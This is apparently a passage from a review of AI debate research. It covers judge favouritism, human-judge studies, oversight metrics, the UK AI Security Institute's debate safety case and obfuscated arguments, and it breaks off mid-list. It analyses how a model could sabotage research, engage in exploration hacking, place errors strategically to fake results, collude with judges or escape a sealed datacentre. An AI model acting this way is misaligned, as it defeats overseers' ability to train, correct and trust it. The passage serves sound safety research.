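Here *c*ₒᵦₛ is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities each model assigns to the possible answers. *c*ₑₓₚ is the agreement expected from two unrelated models that have the same accuracies as the pair being compared and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong answers. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 is the maximum.

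If two models each get 90% of a set of four-option questions right and always assign 100% probability to the option they choose, then by chance both would be right 81% of the time and both would choose the same wrong option 0.3% of the time. Their expected agreement, *c*ₑₓₚ, is therefore about 0.813. If they agree on 90% of the questions, κ is 0.087 divided by 0.187, or about 0.46. If two other models are each right only half the time but also agree on 90% of the questions, their expected agreement is 0.333 and κ is about 0.85, which means that their mistakes overlap far more.

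Goel and colleagues tested for favouritism by having nine models mark written answers from 39 others as right or wrong without an answer key. They calculated the similarity between the judges and the other models from multiple-choice versions of the same 8,707 questions. Judges passed more answers from models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and the share of answers passed.

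One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice questions (51% to 41%). This bias also extended to similar models from other families, so choosing a judge from a different developer may not remove it.

The correlation of 0.84 overstates the bias, because more accurate models both deserve higher marks and tend to resemble a capable judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. It was generally weaker for larger judges but remained significant for all nine.

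A similar pattern appeared when Goel and colleagues trained larger, stronger models on answers from smaller, weaker ones that had already been tuned for the task. On average, the larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, although the smaller models supervising them had reached only 79.2%. The improvement was greatest when the two models initially made different mistakes, presumably because the smaller model had then learned more that the larger one hadn't.

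More capable models also had more mistakes in common. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions. If this continues, developers will find it harder to choose a judge that makes different mistakes from the model it judges, just as they come to rely more on AI judges.

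All of this evidence is correlational. To show that similarity causes the favouritism, researchers would need to make a model less similar to its judge without changing its ability, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. The team left the study of debate for later work. When both debaters are copies of one model, a judge's bias toward that model should help both sides equally. Debate offers less protection against an error that the judge and both debaters share, because the debater on the correct side may be unable to challenge it.

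The Tübingen AI Center, the German research ministry and Open Philanthropy supported the project.

### Judges who already hold an opinion

Human judges have blind spots, and they may have made up their minds about a controversial subject before the debate begins. A team led from the University of California, Los Angeles, studied this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. The researchers chose 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics from 650 people recruited online. The participants judged 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, including the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses and bacteria less well than surgical masks.

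GPT-4o, with access to relevant sources, played both debaters and the consultant. Judges recorded an answer and a confidence level, took part in three rounds of discussion, and then answered again.

| Judges' prior views | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
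| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and by 4.7 among sceptics, a contrast the researchers emphasise. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, and its lead was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy. For sceptics, the 4.7-point difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.2), although one of the paper's chart captions marks it as highly significant.

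The consultancy results suggest that judges trusted the consultant too readily. When a consultant argued for the false answer, 51% of the judges who had started out right gave up the correct answer (about 60% of mainstream judges and 39% of sceptics). When a consultant argued for the correct answer, 75% of the judges who had started out wrong changed their minds.

Debate did more to protect correct beliefs than to correct false ones. Among judges who started out at least 70% confident in the right answer, 13% switched to the wrong one after a debate, compared with 27% after a consultancy. The worry about entrenched error applies most to judges who started out equally confident in the wrong answer. A third of them changed their minds after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, a difference that was not significant.

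The sceptics began with almost the same accuracy as the mainstream judges, so their general views had not made them much less accurate on these claims. A harder test would use claims that one group nearly always gets wrong.

In a further experiment, GPT-4o acted as the judge and took on the participants' backgrounds and beliefs. It reached 78.5% accuracy after debates in which the debaters knew those details, compared with 69.8% when it judged without an assumed identity. After consultancies, the assumed identities also raised its agreement with the participants' verdicts from 52% to 65%. After debates, it agreed with them about two-thirds of the time with or without an assumed identity.

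The US defence research agency DARPA partly funded the study, and OpenAI and the Qatar Computing Research Institute paid for access to models.

### The case against judge accuracy

Debate's lead in the COVID-19 study depended heavily on how badly people did with a consultant. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), of the University of Warwick, the MATS fellowship and ZemblaAI, object to this kind of comparison in general. They argue that when debate beats a consultant who is wrong half the time, this shows only that hearing both sides is better than sometimes hearing just the wrong one.

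They also argue that judge accuracy is the wrong goal for a method meant to train models, because a judge who believes whatever the model says can be very accurate without supervising anything. Google DeepMind had met this problem in 2024 with consultants that chose their own side. On school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would be over 90% accurate.

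Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much a model gains by being truthful. They run the procedure once with the model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. If *p*ₜ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer in the first run, and *p*𝒻 is the probability that the judge gives the false answer in the second, the agent score difference is:

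$$\text{ASD} = \log p_t - \log p_f$$

The score is about 0.29 when a judge believes the truthful model with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6. It falls to zero if the judge gives 0.9 in both cases, because training with that judge would reward lies as much as the truth. In a debate where two copies of a model speak at the same time, both runs produce the same transcript, so the score is just another way to express how well the judge did.

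The team tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as the debaters and consultants. Some of the stronger models had a calculator, which the judge did not. The researchers used a version of the score based on squared errors, which simplifies to 2(*p*ₜ − *p*𝒻) and so has a maximum of 2.

| What the judge had | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
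| Only the question and answers | 1.24 |
| One argument, with no chance to ask questions | 1.23 |
| A consultant it could question | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate performed best, but only slightly better than leaving the judge alone. Consultancy was much worse than no help. The researchers suspect that talking to a consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. The instructions may have contributed, because the consultant was told that its sole goal was to convince the judge and that the truth of its answer did not matter. The judge could also solve most of the problems alone, which left little room for a better method to improve the results.

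The new measure changes the results of the earlier debate experiments less than the criticism suggests. If a consultant argues for the true answer half the time, the judge's average probability on the correct answer is (1 + *p*ₜ − *p*𝒻)/2, which rises and falls with the new measure. Most earlier studies assigned the consultant's answer at random in this way, so switching to the new measure would not change how debate and consultancy rank.

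The choice of measure matters more when a model picks its own answer, as chat models normally do. Someone who wants correct answers from an existing model should care about accuracy. A developer who trains a model on the judge's verdicts needs to know what those verdicts reward, since a model that is mostly honest now may not stay honest.

The agent score difference still depends on a model's ability to imitate a liar when told to. It's also an average, which could hide a rare but disastrous failure, so the researchers suggest looking at the worst scores as well. Anthropic funded the project, and SPAR helped connect the collaborators.

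### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Neither measure shows whether a judge who rejected a bad answer noticed what was wrong with it. A debater might defeat a false claim with a bad argument, and a judge who rewarded this would be teaching debaters to argue badly. Researchers can check for this only if they know in advance where the mistake is. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five collections of worked answers in which experts had identified or checked the errors. Recchia works at Modulo Research, and the others were at Vector Research, Princeton University and Impact Academy.

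The collections cover medicine, mathematics and science, programming, the GPQA questions, and a mixture of law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammatical rules. Some errors occurred naturally in language models' answers. For others, the team asked GPT-4 to insert a mistake, then had people check it. In GPQA, experts often rewrote the faulty solutions to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with a search engine.

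To get reliable labels, the team had two clinicians assess each of the 319 medical answers. The clinicians reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. The team left 97 questions out of its main results because neither clinician chose the official answer.

The researchers also had experts take the same tests as the models. The experts had to decide whether the reasoning was sound and, if it wasn't, explain what was wrong.

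| Material | Experts correctly told sound from flawed | Experts' explanation matched the recorded error |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 58% | 34% |
| Arguments about programs | 92% | 60% |
| Law | 90% | 59% |
| Surgery | 91% | 85% |
| Lojban | 92% | 87% |

The medical questions were especially hard because the team deliberately chose many that GPT-4 got wrong. A low figure in the last column does not always mean the expert was mistaken, since there may be more than one reasonable way to describe a fault. Even so, the experts were clearly better at recognising bad reasoning than at explaining it.

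For the programming material, GPT-4 wrote arguments for and against each of 648 programs. Experts found problems in 323 of the arguments that reached the correct verdict. A judge persuaded by one of these would count as accurate in most debate experiments, despite relying on poor reasoning. When experts had to find the flaw in such an argument, their explanation matched the recorded one only 26% of the time.

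Models showed a similar gap. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini at recognising flawed GPQA solutions, but much worse at identifying the first error. The best models matched or beat the experts on most of the collections. They did worse than the experts on Lojban, but the team tested models from early 2025, and later ones may have caught up.

The collections are still useful when the judge is a small model or a person without the relevant training, because researchers can check whether a debater won by pointing to the real error. They may be less representative of a model trying to avoid detection, which might make different mistakes from the planted ones. Recchia and colleagues also used a Claude model to decide whether two explanations described the same error, which could favour some styles of explanation over others.

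## The UK AI Security Institute's safety argument from debate

The experiments described so far measured how well people and models judge. They did not establish how accurate a judge would have to be, or what else would have to be true, to justify calling a model trained by debate safe to use. In May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a draft of the full safety argument, including the parts for which it had no evidence.

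The British government set up the institute in November 2023 to evaluate advanced AI models before release. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes how its mandate then narrowed towards national security, and how it changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025. The institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* explains why a testing body took up training methods. Its staff thought that AI capabilities were growing faster than ways to contain them. They were already studying "control", meaning safeguards such as monitors and audits that should work even if a model tries to get round them. But they expected control to become unreliable once models were too capable for human auditors, so developers would have to align later models with human intentions.

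Irving, first author of the 2018 debate proposal, joined the institute as chief scientist in 2024 after working at OpenAI and DeepMind. By April 2025 the institute had a new alignment team, and Jacob Pfau presented its plans in a talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (2025). Pfau was also at New York University, and a colleague, Marie Davidsen Buhl, was also at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

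### Splitting one argument into many problems

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind has committed to writing safety cases for future models that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to similar documents. The institute's team writes safety case sketches, which set out the argument for a hypothetical system before anyone can write a complete safety case. Each claim is supported by smaller claims, and those are supported by evidence. The team lists "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the evidence, and leaves a box blank where it has no evidence.

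*UK AISI's Alignment Team*, the research agenda that Benjamin Hilton, Pfau, Buhl and Irving published in May 2025, explains the purpose of the gaps in the argument. Researchers tend to choose problems that are elegant or easy to test, and neglect others that must be solved to complete an argument. The team wanted to turn each gap into a problem that a specialist in a field such as complexity theory or cognitive science could solve without studying the rest of the argument. It thought the existing problems could occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment, and planned to fund some of them through grants. The plan depends on describing the gaps correctly, because even a perfect solution to the wrong subproblem would not help.

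The team focused first on honesty because many routes to large-scale harm involve deception, which lets a system hide what its overseers most need to know. People could also ask an honest system whether a proposed action would cause harm, or have it work on the rest of alignment with less fear of sabotage. Honesty is also easier to define than good values. The sketch defines it as giving correct answers, which is stricter than the everyday meaning, since an honest researcher can be wrong. The team listed finding a better definition as an open problem because a less strict one might be easier to meet.

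It also chose to look for asymptotic guarantees, proofs that a training process will produce a stated property if given enough data, computation and time. Pfau presented these as a middle way between testing a model on examples, which can't cover every case in advance, and proving that a particular model will never misbehave on any input, which seems out of reach. A proof about where training ends up is more feasible, but it applies to a real model only if there is separate evidence that training got there.

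### An AI researcher in a sealed datacentre

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* concerns a company that uses a slightly superhuman model to do AI research. The main danger is that the model sabotages this research, for example by writing a paper with false results that leads the company to trust an unsafe method.

One copy of the model, the oracle, discusses plans with staff and cannot run code. Another, the agent, works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send the agent a question, such as how a program that operates a computer should store recent context. It works for perhaps 12 hours on what would take a person one or two weeks, then returns something like a research paper, and staff reset the datacentre. The company does not ask questions that involve value judgements. Buhl and colleagues work through the argument only for the agent. The oracle would need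 a separate argument because it might manipulate the researchers it talks to.

The company trains the model with prover-estimator debate, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) set out a month later. The developer must then defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers.
3. The model's behaviour stays similar once it is in use.
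4. In this setting, being right most of the time is enough for safety.

The first two claims together imply that the error rate is low at the end of training. The third implies that it stays low during use, and the fourth is that the remaining errors can't do unacceptable damage.

### Has the model learned to play well?

The first claim requires training to reach an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by changing its policy. Buhl and colleagues divide this requirement into three parts. A pair of models that play this well must exist and need only a feasible amount of compute, which they hope to prove. Training must have converged, which developers can check by seeing whether further training still brings gains and by reading some of the outputs. The point where it converged must also be close to the best possible play, rather than a dead end that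 small changes don't improve.

The third part has the least support. Its evidence that training could find the equilibrium in a reasonable time is a result about games small enough to write out as a table, and a debate between language models is too large for that. The sketch names exploration hacking as the main way training could go wrong, but describes this claim as "mostly a hunch" and leaves the evidence box blank.

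In exploration hacking, a model deliberately avoids good answers during training so that they are never rewarded. This is possible because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries. Suppose a debater knows a counterargument that would nearly always win, but hides it from people by using it only once in a million debates. A training run of 100,000 debates would have about a 90% chance of never including it. The debater's score would level off, and to the developer this would look the same as reaching the best possible play.

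The sketch therefore requires "exploration guarantees", evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards. Nobody yet knows how to get them. One idea is to take many samples from a weaker, trusted model and keep the best, which sets a minimum that the stronger model should achieve. Another is to freeze one debater and continue training its opponent. If the frozen debater's rewards hardly fall, the opponent has found little to exploit, which is evidence that the frozen debater had not been holding back. But the two debaters are copies of one model, so if that model has a reason to hold back, the opponent may do so too and not exploit the frozen debater's weaknesses. Buhl and colleagues expect that a solution will need new methods for examining a model's internal workings.

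They still prefer this problem to detecting "scheming", which is hard to define. Whether a model could have earned more reward is a fairly precise question. But the answer is useful only if the reward is trustworthy, because a model that explores more thoroughly under a bad reward finds more ways to exploit it.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models deliberately trained to hold back on chosen tasks could resist later reinforcement learning, although monitors could detect these simple cases. More encouragingly, when Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind instructed a model to behave in a misaligned way and then trained it, it still became more accurate, and more so with debate than without a critic. But the result is little evidence about deliberate resistance, because an instruction is a weak substitute for a model having its own aims. The same researchers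 had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, which suggests that a well-designed game does not automatically produce good play.

### Does the game reward correct answers?

Nobody can check the model's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues support the second claim indirectly. They imagine a process, *M*, that writes out every argument and counterargument on a question and has a judge evaluate every line of reasoning. If each statement allowed ten replies and each line ran for six steps, *M* would need a million judgments, whereas a debate follows one line and needs only one. As in the 2018 proposal, if the debaters play well, that line is supposed to be good evidence of what *M* would have concluded.

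The claim then has two parts: debate gives nearly the same answers as *M*, and *M*'s answers are mostly true. Obfuscated arguments threaten the first part, because debaters with limited computing power might miss a flaw that *M* would find by examining every step. Buhl and colleagues relied on the new protocol to solve this problem and wanted a proof that it did.

The second part faces several difficulties. Some truths may be hard to defend by argument, such as an experienced researcher's sense that a project will fail, which is a problem for a system meant to do research. False claims may also survive if a debater uses a word in different senses in different subclaims, because a judge who sees only one subclaim at a time would miss the switch. An older form of debate with cross-examination penalises such inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate does not.

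The argument also needs stability, meaning that small errors in subclaims do not change the answer to the main question, because training can only approximate *M*. The evidence box for stability is also blank. The consequences are limited because the new protocol returns no answer when a question is unstable, though a system that often returned no answer would be safe but of little use to the company.

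Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal about a stronger model's answers, which they call a narrower prerequisite of this safety case. On programming and logic problems, adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mostly by stopping the judge from approving wrong answers, and had no effect in the other two. Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. This rule is tentative because it rests on only five pairings, but it suggests that a developer would have to check the second claim separately for each new judge and model.

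### Judges who are wrong in unknown places

Even a perfect debate depends on human judgment, which can be mistaken. In the sketch, random mistakes are harmless because they average out over many rounds of training, but debaters can learn to exploit systematic mistakes, as happened with the real monitors described earlier. Buhl and colleagues expected good human input to be among the hardest parts of the argument. The company would also use a model to imitate the human judges, so it would have to show that the model imitated them accurately and did not collude with the debaters.

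*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people read a debate about a detective story and chose between two suspects. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to an early impression. These tactics moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to establish an effect for any single tactic. The researchers kept only debates in which the tactic swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure may overstate the effect of rhetoric in general. However, training a debater to win would select for effective tactics in a similar way.

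The other experiment is relevant to the plan to replace human judges with a model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* asked human and AI judges to choose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. After a debate, human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Nobody had trained these models to imitate human judges, but the results are a reason to test any model trained to do so on debates specifically.

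In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving proposed a way to cope with systematic errors without knowing where they are. Let *H*(*x*) be the human answer to question *x*, and let μ be a distribution of questions. The assumption is that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of them:

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}[H(x)\ \text{is wrong}] \le \varepsilon$$

Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may mark a set of questions as unreliable, as long as they make up no more than a fraction ε of the question distribution μ. Whenever the debate depends on a marked question, Bob can replace the human answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any set of errors within that limit. An argument that depends on one human judgment usually fails because Bob can mark that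 question, but one supported by many different kinds of question may survive.

Choosing μ is difficult. It could be the questions people normally face, but trained debaters may ask very different ones. If people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions and the debaters draw half of their questions from that 1%, the judge will be wrong half the time. μ could instead be the questions that trained debaters actually ask. Developers can observe these, but they would still have to assume that people answer them well.

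A reader asked how to measure ε on questions that have no answer key. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes supply better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it slightly. This second method sets ε by how much error developers can tolerate, and the true error rate may be higher.

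The same reader worried that the rule might give Bob too much power. If all the questions relevant to a narrow topic make up a tiny fraction of μ, Bob could mark them all, and Alice could never establish anything about that topic. The rule therefore seems to need a distribution tied to the subject under debate, which makes the assumption about human accuracy stronger and harder to check.

### Will behaviour stay the same in use?

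A model that is honest in training may behave differently in deployment, either because the tasks are new or because it was pretending to be honest. To support the third claim, the company keeps training the model during deployment. A debate evaluates every action the agent takes, and the company retrains the model on the results after every *k* steps.

Buhl and colleagues give a formula for how much the company could lose compared with using a fully aligned system. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, *T* the total number of decisions and ε′ the error rate that remains after training. The total loss is at most of the order of

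$$\rho k \sqrt{T} + \rho\, \varepsilon' T$$

The first term is the loss from adapting to new conditions. It grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the loss per decision shrinks over time. The second term is the loss from errors that training does not remove, and it stays at ρε′ per decision. Retraining helps with changed conditions, but it uses the same judges, so it won't correct an error that they consistently reward.

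Retraining also corrects a model only after it has made a mistake, which is acceptable if one bad decision does little harm, but not if a single action could be catastrophic. In high-stakes uses, developers would need to know in advance how the model will behave in situations it hasn't met. In *Eliciting bad contexts* (2025), Irving, Joseph Bloom and Tomek Korbak define this as a search problem. A model behaves well in one context but in some sense "knows" of a related context in which it would behave badly, for instance by inserting a security hole into a program. The task is to find the second context, given the first.

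The problem has a simple form, since a solution is a piece of text that makes the model misbehave. A method that worked could also reveal exploration hacking, by finding conditions under which the model plays better than it did in training. But a powerful enough search can make almost any model produce almost any output, so researchers would have to separate contexts that reveal a hidden plan from ones that merely trick the model.

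### Is being right most of the time enough?

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and gets 99.9% of them right, so it makes ten errors on average. To fake a result, it must make three particular errors: dropping a comparison group, altering a data file and misreporting both in the paper. If errors fall independently and at random, all three will occur in about one in a billion runs. If the agent chooses where its errors fall, it can fake the result every time with three of its ten errors and keep the same 99.9% success rate.

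*UK AISI's Alignment Team* raises this problem for asymptotic guarantees in general. Results in learning theory typically guarantee a success rate of 1 − ε and treat the failures as random, but in the worst case for safety, the model controls them. The sketch therefore assumes that every error does as much harm as possible. The developer must estimate *Z*, the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome, and show that the agent can't take that many in one run.

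In the example, *Z* is three, so the average number of errors per run must be below three. That isn't sufficient, because an average doesn't limit the errors in any single run. A model that averages two errors per run could make three in two-thirds of its runs and none in the rest. It could do this without remembering earlier runs by deciding at random each time. To keep such a model from faking more than one result in a thousand, the company would need an average of 0.003 errors per run, or three in every ten million actions.

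As a second safeguard, a version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper's accuracy several times before anyone uses it, and the company rejects the paper unless it passes every time. A flaw with a one-in-ten chance of surviving each debate would survive five independent debates once in 100,000 attempts. But a flaw that exploits a blind spot in the judge may survive all five every time, so repetition gives little protection against the systematic errors that worry the team most.

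Buhl and colleagues list three ways the agent could do serious harm: sabotaging research, smuggling out malicious code and escaping from the datacentre. They work through only the first. They also acknowledge that a model might improve during use until it needs fewer bad actions to do serious harm, or might mislead people slowly through statements that are each true.

### Correct answers that serve a hidden aim

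That last possibility led to a separate problem. Many requests have a large number of good answers, and a model could always choose the ones that suit its own purposes. For example, it could give sound advice about which experiments to run next but never mention a flaw the researchers had overlooked. In *Unexploitable search* (2025), Pfau and Irving asked how to train a model so that its choice among good answers serves no hidden aim.

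Making the choice more random is an obvious remedy, but randomness can appear in the wrong places. A programming model could vary the names of its variables endlessly and still insert the same security hole. Pfau and Irving proposed a game instead:

1. Bob secretly chooses a test that labels some answers "evil".
2. Alice, who can't see the test, gives an answer.
3. If the test does not label the answer evil, Alice wins.
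4. If it does, Bob wins by producing an answer that scores about as well and passes the test.

Alice can't know which feature Bob will test for, so she does best by spreading her answers widely. Pfau and Irving assume that every bad answer has a good one near it with a similar score. Under that assumption, at least half of Alice's answers will be good if computing power is unlimited. They set this low target as a first step and did not know how well the game would work with realistic limits on computing power.

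One critic saw no way to get from half of the answers being good to nearly all of them. Bob could also reverse a test so that it labelled good answers evil, which might push a well-behaved Alice into giving bad answers half the time. The team replied that Bob would do better with narrow tests, most of them unrelated to safety, and that a model with a hidden aim would struggle to satisfy them all while pursuing that aim. But the team conceded that preventing every dangerous answer would need a very strong assumption, which probably fails for security holes in code.

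The critic preferred to penalise the model for departing from how a capable person would continue the same work, which discourages strange behaviour directly. The team objected that this penalty would hold the model near human ability and require a steady supply of human work. The penalty may still be safer for a slightly superhuman model, because it favours behaviour people already understand, while the game only encourages variety.

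### Doubts about debate and the missing experiments

A reader of the agenda did not expect debate to work but welcomed the subproblems as useful for other approaches. The reader also questioned the idea of systematic human error, asking, "if you make your model detailed enough, what error isn't systematic?" For example, a tired judge's mistake looks random to someone who doesn't know when judges get tired.

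The team agreed that it was important for some of the work to be useful without debate, and said that writing the sketch had made exploration hacking seem a larger part of the problem. On human error, it pointed to the ε model, which doesn't require mistakes to be random. The debate would report uncertainty whenever wrong judgments within the allowed fraction could reverse the result. The team admitted that this still requires a "big assumption about humans", though a weaker one than before.

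The reply answers the objection within the ε model, but the sketch still relies on random errors averaging out. Whether an error counts as random here depends on how well the debaters can predict it. As debaters become better at modelling their judges, they can exploit more human errors, so a value of ε measured with weaker debaters could be too low.

A year later, members of the same team were more doubtful. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, examines the kind of AI research the sketch was meant to make safe. Training pressure leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch, and these may not resemble human mistakes. Models that share weights and training data may also repeat one another's errors, so ten studies that agree could be little more evidence than one. The paper warns that debate and similar methods "may not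 work" because they have no good way to combine such correlated evidence.

Besides theory, the agenda called for tests of debate with people and current models, a dataset to show whether obfuscated arguments arise in practice, and measurements of how often small errors change an answer. The institute does not appear to have published a debate experiment of its own by December 2026. Hilton (2025), in *UK AISI Alignment Team*, introduced the team's 2025 series on debate as a combination of theory and empirical evidence, but none of the six listed posts has a title that mentions an experiment. The evidence relevant to the sketch has come from Google DeepMind, universities and independent researchers.

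The institute has run a test related to the danger in the sketch. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues placed four leading models in the role of coding assistants at an AI company and checked whether the models would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed cases. This is evidence about those models, but it doesn't test whether debate would prevent sabotage by a model inclined to attempt it.

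Institute researchers have also considered the human judges. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Buhl and Irving, start from the difficulty of supervising systems that solve expert-level problems yet fail in ways people don't expect. Buhl and Irving had already called, in their 2025 sketch, for research on which systematic errors people make and in which subjects. Without that research, nobody can give a defensible value for ε.

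## Prover-estimator debate and arguments too complex to refute

The UK AI Security Institute's safety case sketch depends on a debate protocol in which a dishonest debater can't win by hiding an error where nobody can find it. Geoffrey Irving of the institute published such a protocol in June 2025 with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras of Google DeepMind. In it, one debater only has to estimate how likely each part of the other's argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw, as earlier protocols required.

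### One false step in a hundred

Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false claim with an argument of 100 steps. One step is false, and neither debater can tell which. The honest debater is confident that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps from experience with similar problems, but has to guess which step to send to the judge. The judge therefore catches the error in 1% of debates, and the dishonest debater wins the rest. Checking ten steps per debate would raise the figure to 10% but take ten times as much human effort.

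A heavy penalty for getting caught would not fix this, because judges make mistakes. If a judge misjudges 1% of steps, a randomly chosen step fails the check about 2% of the time when it comes from the false argument and 1% of the time when it comes from an entirely true one. Honest debaters would therefore incur the penalty about half as often as liars.

Barnes and Christiano describe how a debater can build such an argument without knowing where its flaw is. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks some statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserts that A is true and that A implies F. The first assertion is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true. The debater then splits each assertion in the same way. After seven rounds there are 128 statements, exactly one of them false.

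For example, suppose a number is the product of two large primes, and a dishonest debater insists that it is prime. A quick test can show that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. The debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 100 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. One of these claims is false, but finding it would be nearly as hard for the opponent as factoring the number. Widely used encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring large enough numbers.

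Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that the test is much easier to verify than the search for factors. They were more worried about their physics questions. As far as they could tell, every question they were studying, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string, allowed an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one. The honest arguments were also long. Two had about 30 statements each when less than half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement to side with the honest debater.

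They concluded that a judge could trust a large argument only if it is still small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. The later protocols need arguments that people can check in full or that remain correct despite small errors.

### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, all then at Google DeepMind, avoided obfuscation by requiring one debater to write out all the reasoning in steps small enough for a person to judge. The other debater points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

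This method defeats the liar in the 100-step example if a person can judge every step. The proof assumes the debaters can predict human judgements, so the honest debater can check all 100 steps and find the false one. For an argument of *T* steps, the honest debater needs computing time of about *T* log *T*, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with *T*. The method is called "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

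People may disagree about a step, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One debater leaves out a study and predicts that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the other debater objects, the judge asks human raters, and the first debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

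Small errors in such predictions can add up. The proof therefore limits how much they may affect the conclusion:

$$\big|\Pr[M^{O}=1]-\Pr[M^{O'}=1]\big| \le K \max_z \big|\Pr[O(z)=1]-\Pr[O'(z)=1]\big|$$

Here *M* is the procedure that reaches a conclusion, *O* gives the human answers to its questions *z*, and *O*′ gives slightly different answers. *K* is the largest factor by which *M* can magnify the difference. The number of human judgements grows with *K*². In a chain of 100 uncertain steps that must all hold, *K* is about 100, so *K*² is about 10,000 and checking every step would take fewer judgements.

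A constant number of judgements can also be large. Even with *K* equal to 1, the published rules require the judge to collect about 20 million answers to the disputed question. Proofs like this one often use far larger constants than are needed in practice, and a computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones. Still, the result is about how the required resources grow, and it gives little idea of how much a real debate would need.

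The larger problem is that this method leaves out questions that a model may be able to answer quickly, using learned shortcuts, when an argument that people could check would be too long to write. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024) consider a model whose training has compressed an enormous amount of data into a quick judgement. Justifying that judgement might take as many steps as there were data points.

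If an answer rests on 1,000 such judgements, and justifying each to a person would take 1,000 steps, the full argument has a million steps. A two-stage debate would need only 2,000, because the first debater would list the judgements, the second would dispute one, and the first would write out the steps for that one alone. But the second debater has to know which judgement is wrong, so the problem of obfuscated arguments returns.

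*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a remedy in which the second debater constructs related problems, so that it knows the answers, and gives them to the first. In the factoring example, the second debater could multiply two primes and ask which range contains a factor of the product. If the first debater can't answer, it has no good grounds for its claims about the original number. The remedy worked for some kinds of problems but not others, and the 2025 protocol took a different approach.

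### How prover-estimator debate works

A code reviewer may be fairly sure that a huge, tangled function contains a bug without being able to find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* uses this kind of knowledge. The reviewer, or estimator, can give the function a low probability of working. The programmer who wrote it, or prover, must then supply enough tests to show that the doubt is unreasonable.

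A debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers the main question yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
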